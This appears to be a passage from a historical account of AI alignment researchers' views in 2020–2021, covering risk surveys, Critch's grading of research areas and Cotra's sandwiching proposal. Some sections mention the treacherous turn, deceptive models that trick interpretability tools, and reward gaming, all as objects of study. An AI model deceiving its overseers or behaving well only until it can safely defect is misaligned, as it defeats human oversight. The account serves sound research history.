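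Respondents also estimated the risk if AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with "longtermism", "effective altruism" or "rationality", three overlapping movements that supplied much of the field's staff and funding. The mean rose to 32% and the median to 25%. On average, respondents thought that future work by these movements would reduce the risk by about nine percentage points. Many respondents presumably belonged to one of the movements and were in effect estimating the value of their own careers, so this estimate is more suspect than the others.

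The organiser warned that some respondents might have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the definition, which would lower their answers. Bensinger's survey asked a narrower question but got higher figures, and there are several possible explanations for the difference.

### Limitations and objections

The organisers said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, though they thought the main findings held up. They asked readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. Schuett singled out the unresolved question of whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive. Nobody on the team had experience running surveys. The team had not registered its hypotheses or analysis method before collecting the data, which left it free to look through the results for patterns.

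Clarke came to think that the larger problem was precision. Asking for the probability of a particular scenario assumes that everyone has the same scenario in mind, but many of the ideas in the survey had no definition that most respondents would have accepted. Respondents could interpret a question differently without the organisers noticing. The organisers did notice a problem with one set of questions, which was meant to show what kinds of argument motivated researchers. These questions divided arguments into "general" and "specific", and some respondents rejected or misunderstood the division, so the organisers could draw no clear conclusion. Clarke later thought that they should have included more open questions and seriously considered interviews, in which both sides can check that they mean the same thing.

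A reader on LessWrong found a more specific problem in the definition of a catastrophe due to AI. Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war destroys civilisation that year, but an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. Humanity could have avoided that catastrophe by developing AI differently, so under the definition it counts as due to AI. Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. The organisers replied that they had meant to include them and should have said so in the instructions. Schuett called the criticism justified. His best guess was that most participants had not thought of such cases and that the results were not meaningfully distorted, but he accepted that Filan's experience was evidence against this.

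The objection mainly affects the estimate of total risk, but it also affects the division between scenarios. The War description required that developments in AI had made the war worse, so a war that happened for lack of AI would have to go under "other scenarios", the option with the highest median (20%). Nobody knows how much of that 20% came from such cases, but Filan's uncertainty is a reason not to treat all of it as belief in undiscovered ways for AI to go wrong.

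Another commenter thought it was a mistake to combine the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. If experts gave humanity a 10% chance of getting AI right, that number alone could justify either shutting down all AI research or pouring money into it. The organisers agreed that the number would not settle the matter and had never meant the survey to do so.

### What readers took from it

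The organisers concluded that people should analyse the neglected scenarios in more detail and look for new ones. They acknowledged that progress might be hard, since researchers had already tried to clarify these questions and still disagreed, but they thought so little work had been done that easy gains remained. Shah, summarising the survey for his newsletter, stressed the disagreement instead and saw it as another reason not to take Bensinger's results too seriously.

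In a March 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxime Riché tried to derive priorities from the survey. He matched each scenario to a field that would make it less likely. He calculated that working to improve cooperation would be only half as important as working on the hard version of the alignment problem, and that partial or naive alignment work would be as important as the hard version. He found this puzzling and asked whether it made sense.

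Clarke doubted that the survey could support such a calculation, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field corresponded to a single scenario. Improving certain kinds of cooperation, for instance, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He also thought comparing specific plans would be more useful than comparing broad fields.

Riché only partly agreed. He argued that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort across several fields and seek better estimates, and that it justifies ignoring the survey only if more reliable information exists elsewhere. He accepted that his model should be more precise, but noted that broad comparisons take much less effort. He then asked whether technical alignment, governance, cooperation and the prevention of misuse were all within a factor of ten of one another in importance, leaving aside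 how neglected or tractable each was. Clarke did not answer that question in the thread.

Going by the medians alone, the answer to Riché's narrower question is probably yes, since 50% for the three misalignment scenarios is only four or five times the median for war. But the medians are little help in deciding where a researcher should work, because the survey has no information about what share of any risk a project could remove. Removing a fifth of a 10% risk would be worth as much as removing a twenty-fifth of a 50% risk.

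Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten brought the survey to a wider audience and added some details from the full paper. People in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried more about failing to solve hard optimisation problems. Reading from a graph, he estimated the difference as roughly 10% versus 15%. He was surprised that the scenarios were rated nearly equal. He had expected war and misuse to rank above superintelligence, if only because people could destroy themselves by ordinary means before stranger scenarios became possible.

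He concluded that concerns had diversified over the previous few years, that people in the field had no single picture of what would go wrong, and that even those who worked on aligning AI mostly gave a low probability, about 10%, to unaligned AI causing human extinction. The survey supports the first two conclusions, with the reservations already given about the 69% figure and about how much of the disagreement was noise. It does not support the third as he worded it. The 10% covered every existential catastrophe due to AI, including wars, misuse and futures in which people survive but squander their potential, so a consistent respondent would give extinction by unaligned AI at most the same probability, and usually a lower one. The organisers had also invited governance researchers, so not everyone who answered worked on aligning AI.

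## How researchers judged particular research directions, 2020 to early 2021

Riché had to infer research priorities from risk scenarios, and no published poll from 2019 to 2021 appears to have asked alignment researchers to rate or rank research agendas. Later polls did, including the one behind AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes a study in which fifteen researchers judged which questions and methods deserved priority in AI forecasting, a field close to alignment. Most of them came from the online community where alignment researchers published. The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The panel considered what to forecast, how to measure and model progress, and how to forecast far ahead, and thought that a wide variety of methods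 were worth pursuing. Their answers concern forecasting, so they do not help in choosing between alignment approaches such as debate and value learning. The study does show that a small ranking exercise was feasible in 2020, and one could have been tried for alignment.

The best remaining evidence is what individual researchers wrote and what their colleagues wrote back.

### Shah's forecast and the place of inner alignment

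In July 2020 Ought, a research organisation that studied ways of delegating reasoning, ran a competition to predict how Shah would revise one of his forecasts. Shah imagined interviewing the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia, and counting only those whose work related to AGI. He was forecasting when at least half of this group would understand the alignment community's main concerns and agree that people should solve at least one of them before building superintelligent AGI.

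To make the question precise, he listed the concerns that counted: reward gaming, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers meant; the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same pursuit of power and resources; and the difficulties of value learning. He left out inner alignment, the problem of mesa-optimisers having goals that differ from the intended ones, "because the safety community hasn't converged on the importance of inner alignment". He was reporting other people's disagreement, since a year earlier he had himself expected the problem to arise.

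Shah read the field's output for his newsletter, so his impression deserves some weight, though it was not based on a count of researchers. The disagreement matters for prosaic alignment because much of that work tries to reward the right behaviour. If the harder problem is that a system can earn the reward while pursuing something else, better rewards will only partly solve alignment.

He was pessimistic about AI researchers at large. He put the chance that half of them already met his test at 0.1%, that they would do so within twenty years at about 35%, and that they would do so only after 2100 or never at another 35%. After reading the replies, he raised the first figure to 3% and the last to 40%. His test was much stricter than the 2019 survey's question about safety research, which a person could answer without having heard of reward gaming.

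Ethan Perez, whose entry came closest to the revised forecast, thought agreement depended on a researcher's field. In his view, many people at laboratories focused on reinforcement learning, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, accepted the concerns, while researchers in natural language processing had almost no understanding of them. By this account, GPT-3 belonged to a field whose researchers knew little about alignment, although it came from a laboratory where people knew a good deal about it.

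### Critch's marks for ten research areas

In November 2020, Andrew Critch graded ten areas of AI research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He had written about agent foundations, alone and with MIRI researchers. Shah's earlier *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* had described the field's topics without grading them.

He scored each area out of ten on three criteria. Helpfulness is how much new results in the area would reduce existential risk, allowing for everyone who might use them, including people who would use them harmfully. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about existential risk would gain by learning the area. Neglect is how far technical progress in the area falls short of what he thought necessary. He estimated neglect for 2015 and 2020 and predicted it for 2030.

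| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
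| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective and said he had written the post with almost no deference to other researchers. They are one well-informed person's opinions, which he offered to start a debate.

Critch gave his lowest mark for helpfulness to preference learning and robustness, both of which are central to prosaic alignment. Preference learning trains systems on people's choices and ratings, and his examples included a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human feedback. Robustness research tries to keep a system reliable in situations unlike those in its training. He thought companies would use progress in either area mainly to release products sooner, which would leave governments less time to agree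 on treaties about AI. Advertisers want to model people's preferences to get them to click, and companies can't sell systems that fail whenever conditions change.

His objection extended to alignment research in general. Most of it concerned one person and one system, while he expected the hardest risks to come from interactions among many people and systems. He considered two ways it might still reduce existential risk. Aligning a system with one person might serve as a model for aligning AI with humanity as a whole, but he thought this ignored the complications of having many parties. Someone might also use an aligned system to make the world safe from other AI, which he thought came close to taking over the world.

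Critch's low marks came from a worry about what would happen if prosaic alignment worked, rather than from doubt that it would. In 2011 he had come to believe that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research. By 2020 he expected preference learning and alignment to take off too, and to create a need for research on how all these obedient systems would coexist. Someone who thought preference learning was bound to fail could also have given it a 1.

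The high marks Critch gave follow from how he thought technical research helps. He thought its main benefit was to prepare for the demands that governments and the public would make of AI companies over the next 10 to 30 years. A company can plausibly call a demand unreasonable if the technique that would satisfy it is ten years away. If researchers have already published the technique, that is harder to argue, and the demand is more likely to become a law or a professional standard. Interpretability research helps with this and also stops developers from misjudging what they have built. Critch thought its most important use might be to let rival companies and countries see into one another's systems, which would make agreements between them easier. He gave a 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into a group decision, because he expected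 events to move too fast for people to govern unaided.

He gave agent foundations only a 3 because he thought it could do a great deal of good or of harm. To explain the good, he imagined a basic operation, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system, happening a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of them causes a disaster, people must be about 99.99994% sure of each one, which requires a very exact understanding of how agents make decisions. But the same understanding could help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build an extremely capable decision-maker whose goals conflict with human survival. He guessed that MIRI's small staff produced about half the world's progress in this area. A reader posting as Raemon later commented that the table doesn't distinguish areas that help little from areas that both help and harm, and that the 3 for agent foundations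 had at first been misleading.

Critch gave a 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together. He expected companies to use it to run fleets of machines. Even research on cooperation worried him, since the machines might learn to cooperate with one another and leave people out.

### The replies to Critch

Christiano replied in the comments on Critch's post that alignment research had a more direct benefit than the two Critch had considered. He argued that developers who can control what their systems pursue are less likely to release ones that pursue things nobody wants. He could not tell which part of this argument Critch rejected, and suggested that Critch might think developers would gain this control anyway, that they would not release a system without it, or that other risks were larger. He suspected that most of the post's unusual conclusions came from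 unusual estimates of how large various risks were.

In discussing robustness research, Critch and Christiano used different models of how companies decide to release a product. Critch assumed that a company waits until its system reaches a fixed level of reliability, so better research brings the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano suggested that companies trade reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If a company releases its system once its overall quality is high enough, progress on reliability makes the released system somewhat slower and more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. Neither supported his model with actual cases.

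They also disagreed about what work would remain once each system served its user. Christiano expected firms and governments to use aligned systems, and the systems to take part in markets and democracies. He thought improving institutions was one of the most important things anyone could do, but did not think computer scientists were the best people to do it. In a later reply, Critch argued that making every individual more powerful does not by itself make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, by being transparent and visibly fair. By then he attributed the largest share of the existential risk he expected to problems other than conflict between a single system and its users or makers.

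Shah thought that even someone who accepted Critch's priorities should value work close to preference learning, because most public demands will be vague, such as a demand that systems be fair. To meet that demand, researchers must work out which behaviour counts as fair, find a training signal that rewards it, and make sure the system still behaves that way in new situations. Much of preference learning is about finding such signals, and the last task is robustness. He expected this approach to work within a decade for some demands, for example that language systems should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. In a draft for his newsletter, he suggested that he and Critch might agree that companies had strong incentives to align their systems. If so, they differed mainly over whether ordinary governance could handle the remaining problems, and Shah was much more optimistic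 that it could.

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, tried to identify the quantities that the disagreement depended on. She distinguished "atomic" alignment, of one AI system with one user, from "social" alignment, of all AI systems with society as a whole. In her view, if atomic alignment falls behind AI's capabilities, the outcome resembles Bostrom's paperclip illustration. If only social alignment falls behind, a small minority may gain absolute power and abuse it. Which should come first depends on how quickly each would advance by default, how difficult each is, whether social alignment can progress before atomic alignment does, and how bad minority rule would be for everyone else. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should come first and asked for detailed arguments about these quantities. The thread contained few, although Critch replied with a second post describing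 the failures he had in mind.

Some readers questioned the areas Critch favoured. Daniel Filan thought the post treated public demands for accountability as good by default, when many are unjust or useless. Established companies, for instance, often win over their regulators and get rules that favour them over newcomers. He still thought that letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably reduce existential risk, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may judge a firm's technology with less bias. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, doubted that regulation had to wait for research. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development and can keep a product off the market if the process is inadequate. Governments could impose the same rules on AI companies without any technical advance, so he rated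 interpretability, fairness and accountability research lower than Critch did.

### Cotra's case for practising on large models

Four months after Critch gave preference learning a 1, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy argued for much more work of a closely related kind in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which she wrote in a personal capacity. Her main example was GPT-3. She thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, because it had been trained on a vast amount of writing about illness. It did not reliably do so, because it had learned to continue a text as some internet user might. Cotra proposed that researchers practise closing gaps like this one, between what a model could do and what people could get it to do. She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to beat some large group of people at a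 particular task, even if experts were still better.

She wanted tasks with no exact measure of success. A Go program can learn from wins and losses, and that signal stays correct however strong the program becomes. The quality of advice can't be calculated that way, so people have to judge it, and the model may know more than they do.

Cotra's suggested method, sandwiching, places the model between two groups of people. For example, a model might have the potential to program better than people who cannot code but worse than professionals. The people who cannot code must train it, with whatever assistance researchers can devise, until it does as well as it would have with professional trainers. The professionals take no part in the training and only check the results. If the same tools worked across several tasks and levels of skill, Cotra saw no particular reason they would stop working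 once models became slightly better than the best humans, when no human experts could check the results.

Nine months after GPT-3 appeared, Cotra still considered direct work on aligning the largest models a new area. The closest existing work was a 2020 project, led by Christiano at OpenAI, that used human feedback to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. She guessed that without him nothing of similar scale and quality would have appeared for another year or so. She divided other alignment research into conceptual work, experiments in games and simple simulated worlds, and mainstream machine-learning safety. She estimated that people concerned about long-term risk had put significantly more time and money into these three than into projects like the summarisation work. She thought this was partly because researchers had formed most of their agendas before 2019, when no accessible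 model could beat people at tasks of this kind.

She thought the work could grow because it needed engineers more than rare theoretical talent. She estimated that a good software engineer might retrain in 6 to 12 months, and that the work might eventually make up 1% or 5% of all machine-learning activity.

Cotra conceded that her proposal did little about the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it can safely stop, like the influence-seekers in Christiano's essay. She argued that most other alignment research did not attempt a solution either, that milder forms of the problem would probably appear first, and that a significant part of the risk came from more ordinary failures. She also answered the objection behind Critch's low mark, that companies would do the work anyway. She wrote that companies mostly scaled up general models or added knowledge specific to one application,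 and that very few if any were looking for general ways to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors.

One commenter doubted that such supervision was possible without new ideas, and compared it to hiring a lawyer. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract but cannot judge the drafting, while the lawyer can judge the drafting but doesn't fully know what she wants. The commenter argued that people have had centuries to solve this, yet an owner who also knows the law still usually gets a much better contract. Cotra agreed that sandwiching might require conceptual progress, but thought that attempting it could produce some.

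### What Yudkowsky and Hubinger answered

Cotra had shown a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both at MIRI, who commented on it in early March 2021. The draft included her guess that most MIRI researchers thought this work very unpromising or harmful, and that MIRI regarded virtually all research done elsewhere as nearly useless. Yudkowsky objected that this was unfair. He wrote that every year or two he checked whether Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, had all the resources he could use, or reminded Open Philanthropy that he wished it could spend a billion dollars on such research. Cotra was surprised, and replaced the passage with one that credited him with "cautious relative optimism" compared with his view of other work outside MIRI. He endorsed the new wording. Cotra worked for one of the field's main funders and knew many of its researchers,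 but she had still misjudged MIRI's view. Her mistake is a reason to be careful with anyone's summary of what a group in this field believed.

Yudkowsky's optimism was limited by how opaque models were. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it, and people could only try to influence the model from outside by rewording the prompt or training it further. He wrote that if systems were still this opaque when they surpassed humans, "we are all immediately dead". He therefore had more hope for methods of examining a model's internals. He advised Cotra to state the problem and leave the method open, because he thought that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work especially well.

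He was wary of applying results from sandwiching experiments to systems that nobody can check. A method might succeed in an experiment only because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or because the world had not changed between training and use. He wanted researchers to list such conditions rather than assume their results would carry over. But he agreed with Cotra that it would be much safer to meet serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

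Hubinger called research on making language models transparent the most valuable direction within standard machine learning. He hoped it would help developers avoid producing a deceptive model, because he thought they would already have lost if a model was actively trying to trick their tools. His first reaction to Cotra's proposal was that a team trying to get good medical advice from GPT-3 would spend most of its effort on engineering specific to medicine. He preferred the goal of getting GPT-3 to answer honestly. Cotra replied that people would then correct mistakes they could easily notice and neglect cases where the model knew more than they did. Her reply made Hubinger more favourable to her framing, though he still feared "a lot of useless product engineering".

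Both of them wanted more work on existing models, but they thought it pretty likely that the best-known plan for it, Christiano's own theoretical programme, was aiming at something impossible. By Cotra's account, he assumed that a method was unsafe unless there was an argument in advance that it was safe. She thought a less strict approach might work, depending on how neural networks turned out to behave.

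### Points of agreement and division

Researchers who disagreed about much else supported interpretability. Critch gave it a joint top mark, Hubinger ranked a version of it first among standard machine-learning research, and Yudkowsky wanted to spend more on it than anyone knew how to spend. Cotra was interested but unsure what the work would look like when a model knew more than the people studying it. Critch wanted interpretability to help institutions trust and police one another, while Yudkowsky wanted it to give warning before a system became dangerous. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that he and a colleague preferred the word "understandability" because they did not want to sound as if they meant ordinary transparency research. Some of these researchers may therefore have been supporting different work under the same name.

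Researchers disagreed about learning from human feedback, but not along the lines of prosaic versus foundational approaches. Critch expected companies to do the work anyway, while Cotra thought they would leave out the most important part. Shah also relied on companies' incentives, but thought the research was useful for meeting public demands. Yudkowsky doubted that training from outside would make a model's thinking any clearer, but he admired the summarisation project enough to say that MIRI might fund an equally good proposal if Open Philanthropy did not. Hubinger had similar reservations, but also considered the project a good example of the work he wanted.

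These exchanges were mostly about how to make machine-learning systems safe, and few participants questioned whether such systems were worth studying. This is weaker evidence of general agreement than it may seem, because nearly all the participants were responding to posts about machine-learning research, and someone who thought the subject was not worth pursuing had little reason to join in.

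## The May 2021 survey of the level of risk

Christiano suspected that he and Critch disagreed about research mainly because they estimated the risks differently. Few researchers had published such estimates. In May 2021, prompted by an argument over a single number, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed a large part of the field for their estimates.

### The argument that prompted the survey

Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) gave a roughly 5% chance that by 2070 misaligned AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith reached this estimate by breaking the case for catastrophe into six premises and giving each a probability. He wrote the report as part of an Open Philanthropy project and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 April.

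Bensinger objected two days later that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which seemed to him far too confident. He suspected that the method was at fault, since six steps with a 60% chance each multiply to less than 5%, and the product will be too low if the catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps. Carlsmith agreed that this was a danger and had included an appendix with fewer premises, but he thought that leaving a claim undivided can make it harder to see how many separate things it requires. He was also unsure of his figure and gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

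Bensinger's wider complaint was that people worried about AI understated the risk when they wrote for the public. In 2017 the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours put the chance of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years at 1 to 10%. That September, after corresponding with other researchers, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would say there was a greater than 10% chance that researchers fail to solve some technical safety problem and the future permanently loses much of its value.

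Shah offered to bet against the claim if Bensinger still believed it, and also doubted that it had been true in 2017. Carlsmith said the claim was in some tension with what he had heard from researchers outside MIRI, and that he would like to see more public data. Bensinger opened his survey on 3 May, three days after his first comment.

### Who received it and who answered

Bensinger originally planned to ask one question of technical safety researchers at the five organisations in his prediction. Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy and people who worked on strategy and forecasting. Carl Shulman suggested a question similar to the second one Bensinger eventually asked.

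The survey ran until 26 May, though some people did not receive it until the 17th. Bensinger sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked a representative at each of OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to pass it to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of work on them.

Forty-four of about 117 people responded, a rate of roughly 38%. The 117 is approximate because Bensinger relied on his representatives' counts. CHAI's representative gave a figure from memory that might have been off by one or two. FHI's representative shared the survey widely and thought that five to eight of the recipients might not belong in the group. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes posted it in a chat channel with 85 members and told people to reply only if they fitted the description. The 117 includes her guess at how many of them did.

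Twenty-seven respondents gave an affiliation. Ten were from FHI, six from OpenAI, five from MIRI, four from Open Philanthropy and two from CHAI or elsewhere at Berkeley. Nobody named DeepMind, but some of the 17 respondents who left the question blank may have worked there. Respondents could also tick boxes to say they had done a lot of technical safety research or a lot of governance and strategy research. Twenty-six ticked only the technical box, ten only the governance box, two both and six neither.

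This was a smaller sample than the August 2020 one, with a lower response rate, but it included current OpenAI staff.

### The two questions

Bensinger asked two questions about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the research question, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and in the misalignment question, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Respondents could enter any probability. Bensinger used the term "existential risk" in the survey's title but not in the questions, because people often take it to mean extinction.

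The question of whether humanity will do "enough" research needs a point of comparison, so Bensinger told respondents in a note to compare the actual future with that of an otherwise similar world that put a huge effort into technical safety. He suggested imagining a technology that runs copies of human minds on computers, so that ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers could work on safety for what they would experience as 200 years, well before anyone built AGI. The technology would change nothing else about the world. He did not want respondents to compare the future with one in which God hands humanity a perfect program.

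The research question therefore covers only losses that this effort would prevent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that misaligned systems will ruin the future, and that the ten thousand researchers would prevent two in five of those disasters. That person should answer 50% to the misalignment question and 20% to the research question. The researchers might also prevent disasters unrelated to misalignment, which would raise only the answer to the research question.

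Some readers found the comparison hard to use. In late May, before releasing the results, Bensinger published his methods in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021) and invited people to guess the answers. Michael Aird, who kept a database of published risk estimates, first answered the research question with 2.5%, then raised his answer to 4% after reading the note. He thought that researchers with 200 years to spend would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems were not technical. He expected them to work on moral philosophy, political science and governance as well, and to disguise that work as technical if told to stick to technical safety. On this reading, the question measures what could be gained from two centuries of careful thought about almost any subject.

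### Why people answered the questions differently

Of the 43 respondents who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher probability for the misalignment question than for the research question, 9 gave the same probability for both, and 5 gave a higher probability for the research question.

One respondent gave 10% and 12%. The misalignment figure was higher because the people who build AGI might ignore the recommendations of technical research. A MIRI researcher who gave 26% and 66% listed this reason and two others, that safe systems might always be less capable than unsafe ones, so that competition favours the unsafe ones, and that alignment might be impossible. The respondent with the widest gap, 20% and 90%, thought that avoiding catastrophe would take major efforts of many other kinds as well as enough technical research.

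An OpenAI researcher who answered 15% and 30% was unsure how the imaginary researchers related to the people who would build the system. If the researchers hand over a blueprint, the builders might not follow it. If the researchers spend the 200 years building the first AGI themselves, the outlook is much better, and the respondent would have given about the same answer to both questions.

A respondent who gave 10% to the research question and only 5% to the misalignment question reasoned in the opposite direction. This respondent thought that humanity might lose much of the future's value through failures of coordination, such as nuclear war or climate change, and that a massive research effort might fix some of those failures even if it had to work through technical AI research.

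The gap between a person's two answers gives some idea of how much they thought technical research could achieve, but not of which research they had in mind. Bensinger defined technical safety research as good technical work on getting highly capable systems to produce reliably beneficial outcomes, which covers both agent foundations and training language models on human feedback.

### The results

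The mean answers were about 30% for the research question and 40% for the misalignment question, and the medians were 20% and 30%. These figures exclude one respondent who gave only ranges, 10 to 50% and 10 to 90%, and said that any single number would be too unstable.

Answers ranged from about 2% to 98% on both questions. On misalignment, nine people gave 10% or less and thirteen gave more than 50%. The middle half of the answers fell between 15% and 63%, so the median of 30% is a poor guide to what a typical respondent believed.

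The table gives the mean answers by affiliation, next to the forecasts that one reader made for the misalignment question before seeing any results.

| Affiliation | Respondents | Research question, mean | Misalignment question, mean | Reader's forecast, misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 18% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 8% |
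| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 15% |
| None given | 16 | 33% | 45% | no forecast |

The reader's and Aird's forecasts were too low for every organisation. Aird had expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the research question. Both correctly guessed that MIRI's estimates would be far higher than the rest.

Most of these groups are too small for their means to be very informative. The two respondents from CHAI or Berkeley answered 15% and 63% on misalignment, so the mean of 39% is close to neither. One spent about three minutes on the questions. The other wrote that a few more hours' thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points.

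Respondents who gave high probabilities were more likely to leave substantive comments, and Bensinger could not explain why. The comments alone therefore make respondents as a group seem more pessimistic than they were.

An OpenAI researcher with about six years in the field gave 10% and 30%, and noted that these estimates had barely changed in the previous two years, during which GPT-2 and GPT-3 were released. The researcher wondered whether to look for evidence that could change them. Another respondent suspected that one of their answers was anchored on things they had said a year or two earlier. These are two people out of 44, but Bensinger did not ask the others whether their views had changed.

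Some readers wondered whether the highest answers were mistakes. One asked if a few people had estimated the chance of a ruined future given misalignment, rather than the chance of both. Bensinger replied that he knew at least one person in the field whose estimate was that high, and that he expected the respondents had meant what they wrote. He was clearly right about the person who gave 98% and 96%, whose comment described the default outcome as instant death and machines that fill the universe with paperclips.

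Shah worried more that readers would take the figures at face value. He called them "ridiculously non-robust" and asked people not to cite the survey as showing that experts expect a 30% chance of doom.

### The 2017 prediction

To check his 2017 guess, Bensinger counted only respondents who named one of the five organisations in the prediction and had done technical or strategy research. Eleven of those 19 (58%) gave a probability above 10% on the research question, well short of the 80% in his guess. Among the 15 who had done technical research, ten did (67%). He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on the original claim. He also thought he should have hedged more when he repeated it.

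The result depends heavily on whether the threshold is "more than 10%" or "at least 10%", because 10% was the most common answer to the research question. Of the eight people who fell short, five had answered exactly 10%. If Bensinger had predicted that 80% of researchers would give at least 10%, he would have been right, since 16 of 19 (84%) did. The choice of question matters nearly as much, since 15 of the same 19 people gave more than 10% to the misalignment question. Bensinger fairly tested his guess on the research question because its wording was closer to what he had predicted.

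The results support Shah and Carlsmith more than Bensinger. All five MIRI respondents gave more than 10%, but only six of the 14 people from the other organisations did, which fits Carlsmith's statement that the claim did not match his evidence about researchers outside MIRI. But only three of those 14 gave less than 10%, so many of the specialists were above the 1 to 10% range that Bensinger had complained about, and most of the others were at its upper edge.

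### Why the figures were higher than in August 2020

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the median estimate of total risk was 10% and the mean was 23%. For Bensinger's misalignment question, the median was 30% and the mean was 40%.

The August estimates were lower than the May ones, even though the August question was broader. It covered every kind of AI catastrophe, including war and misuse, while the May misalignment question covered a single cause. If the same people had answered both consistently, the August figures would have been at least as high. At least half of the August respondents chose 10% or less, compared with nine of 43 on the misalignment question in May and 16 of 43 on the research question.

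Aird found that the May results were about the fourth highest when set beside the roughly fifteen estimates in his database. He would have expected the answers of 44 people, many from organisations that had supplied the earlier estimates, to fall near the middle. He, Bensinger and one of the August organisers then discussed possible reasons, only some of which can be settled from the published answers.

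#### The people who answered

The most obvious difference is that 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation in May were from MIRI (five of 27), against 2% in August (one of 43). Bensinger checked whether his MIRI colleagues had been unusually keen to reply, and found that they had received about 15% of the invitations.

MIRI's high answers must have raised the mean, but they do not explain the medians. Without the five MIRI respondents, the median on the misalignment question is still 30%, and the mean falls from 40% to 35%. On the research question, the median falls from 20% to 15%. Some MIRI researchers may have left their affiliation blank, so a stricter check keeps only the 22 people who named another organisation. Their median on misalignment was 26% and their mean 28%. That mean is not far above August's mean of 23%, but the median is still more than twice August's median.

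The two surveys also went to different organisations. Only Bensinger's went to OpenAI, but OpenAI's respondents gave lower answers than any other group, so including them lowered his figures. FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy were on both lists, which allows a closer comparison. Sixteen people from these three answered in May, with a median of 25% on misalignment. The policy and global-risk groups on the August list may have given lower estimates, but the August organisers did not publish results by organisation, so nobody outside the team can check.

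Bensinger's answers give this some support. The ten people who had done only governance or strategy research gave a median of 16.5% on misalignment and 12% on the research question. The 26 who had done only technical research gave medians of 35% and 22.5%. Without the MIRI researchers, the technical group's medians were 30% and 20%, still well above the governance group's. An August sample with many governance researchers would probably have produced a lower median. This may explain a good part of the gap, but ten people are too few to say with much confidence how much, and even their medians were above August's 10%.

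Bensinger added that his survey was much shorter, so it might have drawn in busier people, or people less interested in forecasting, who would never have finished the August questionnaire. He also expected his sample to include more alignment researchers who had given little thought to forecasting. This is a guess, because the answers do not show how much thought respondents had given the subject before the survey.

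Both surveys invited people because of the work they had chosen, and people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose work on long-term AI. Neither survey could correct for this selection, which would have affected the results even if everyone had replied. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to citing a survey of researchers working on long-term AI at OpenAI and DeepMind without mentioning this sort of selection. The selection is a reason to doubt that either set of figures reflects the real risk, but it does not help to explain why the two sets differ.

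#### The wording

The August survey's organiser thought that the two surveys' definitions of catastrophe were meant to be nearly the same, but that a future with "drastically less" value than it could have had sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe. If any August respondents took "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, that would have lowered the August figures further.

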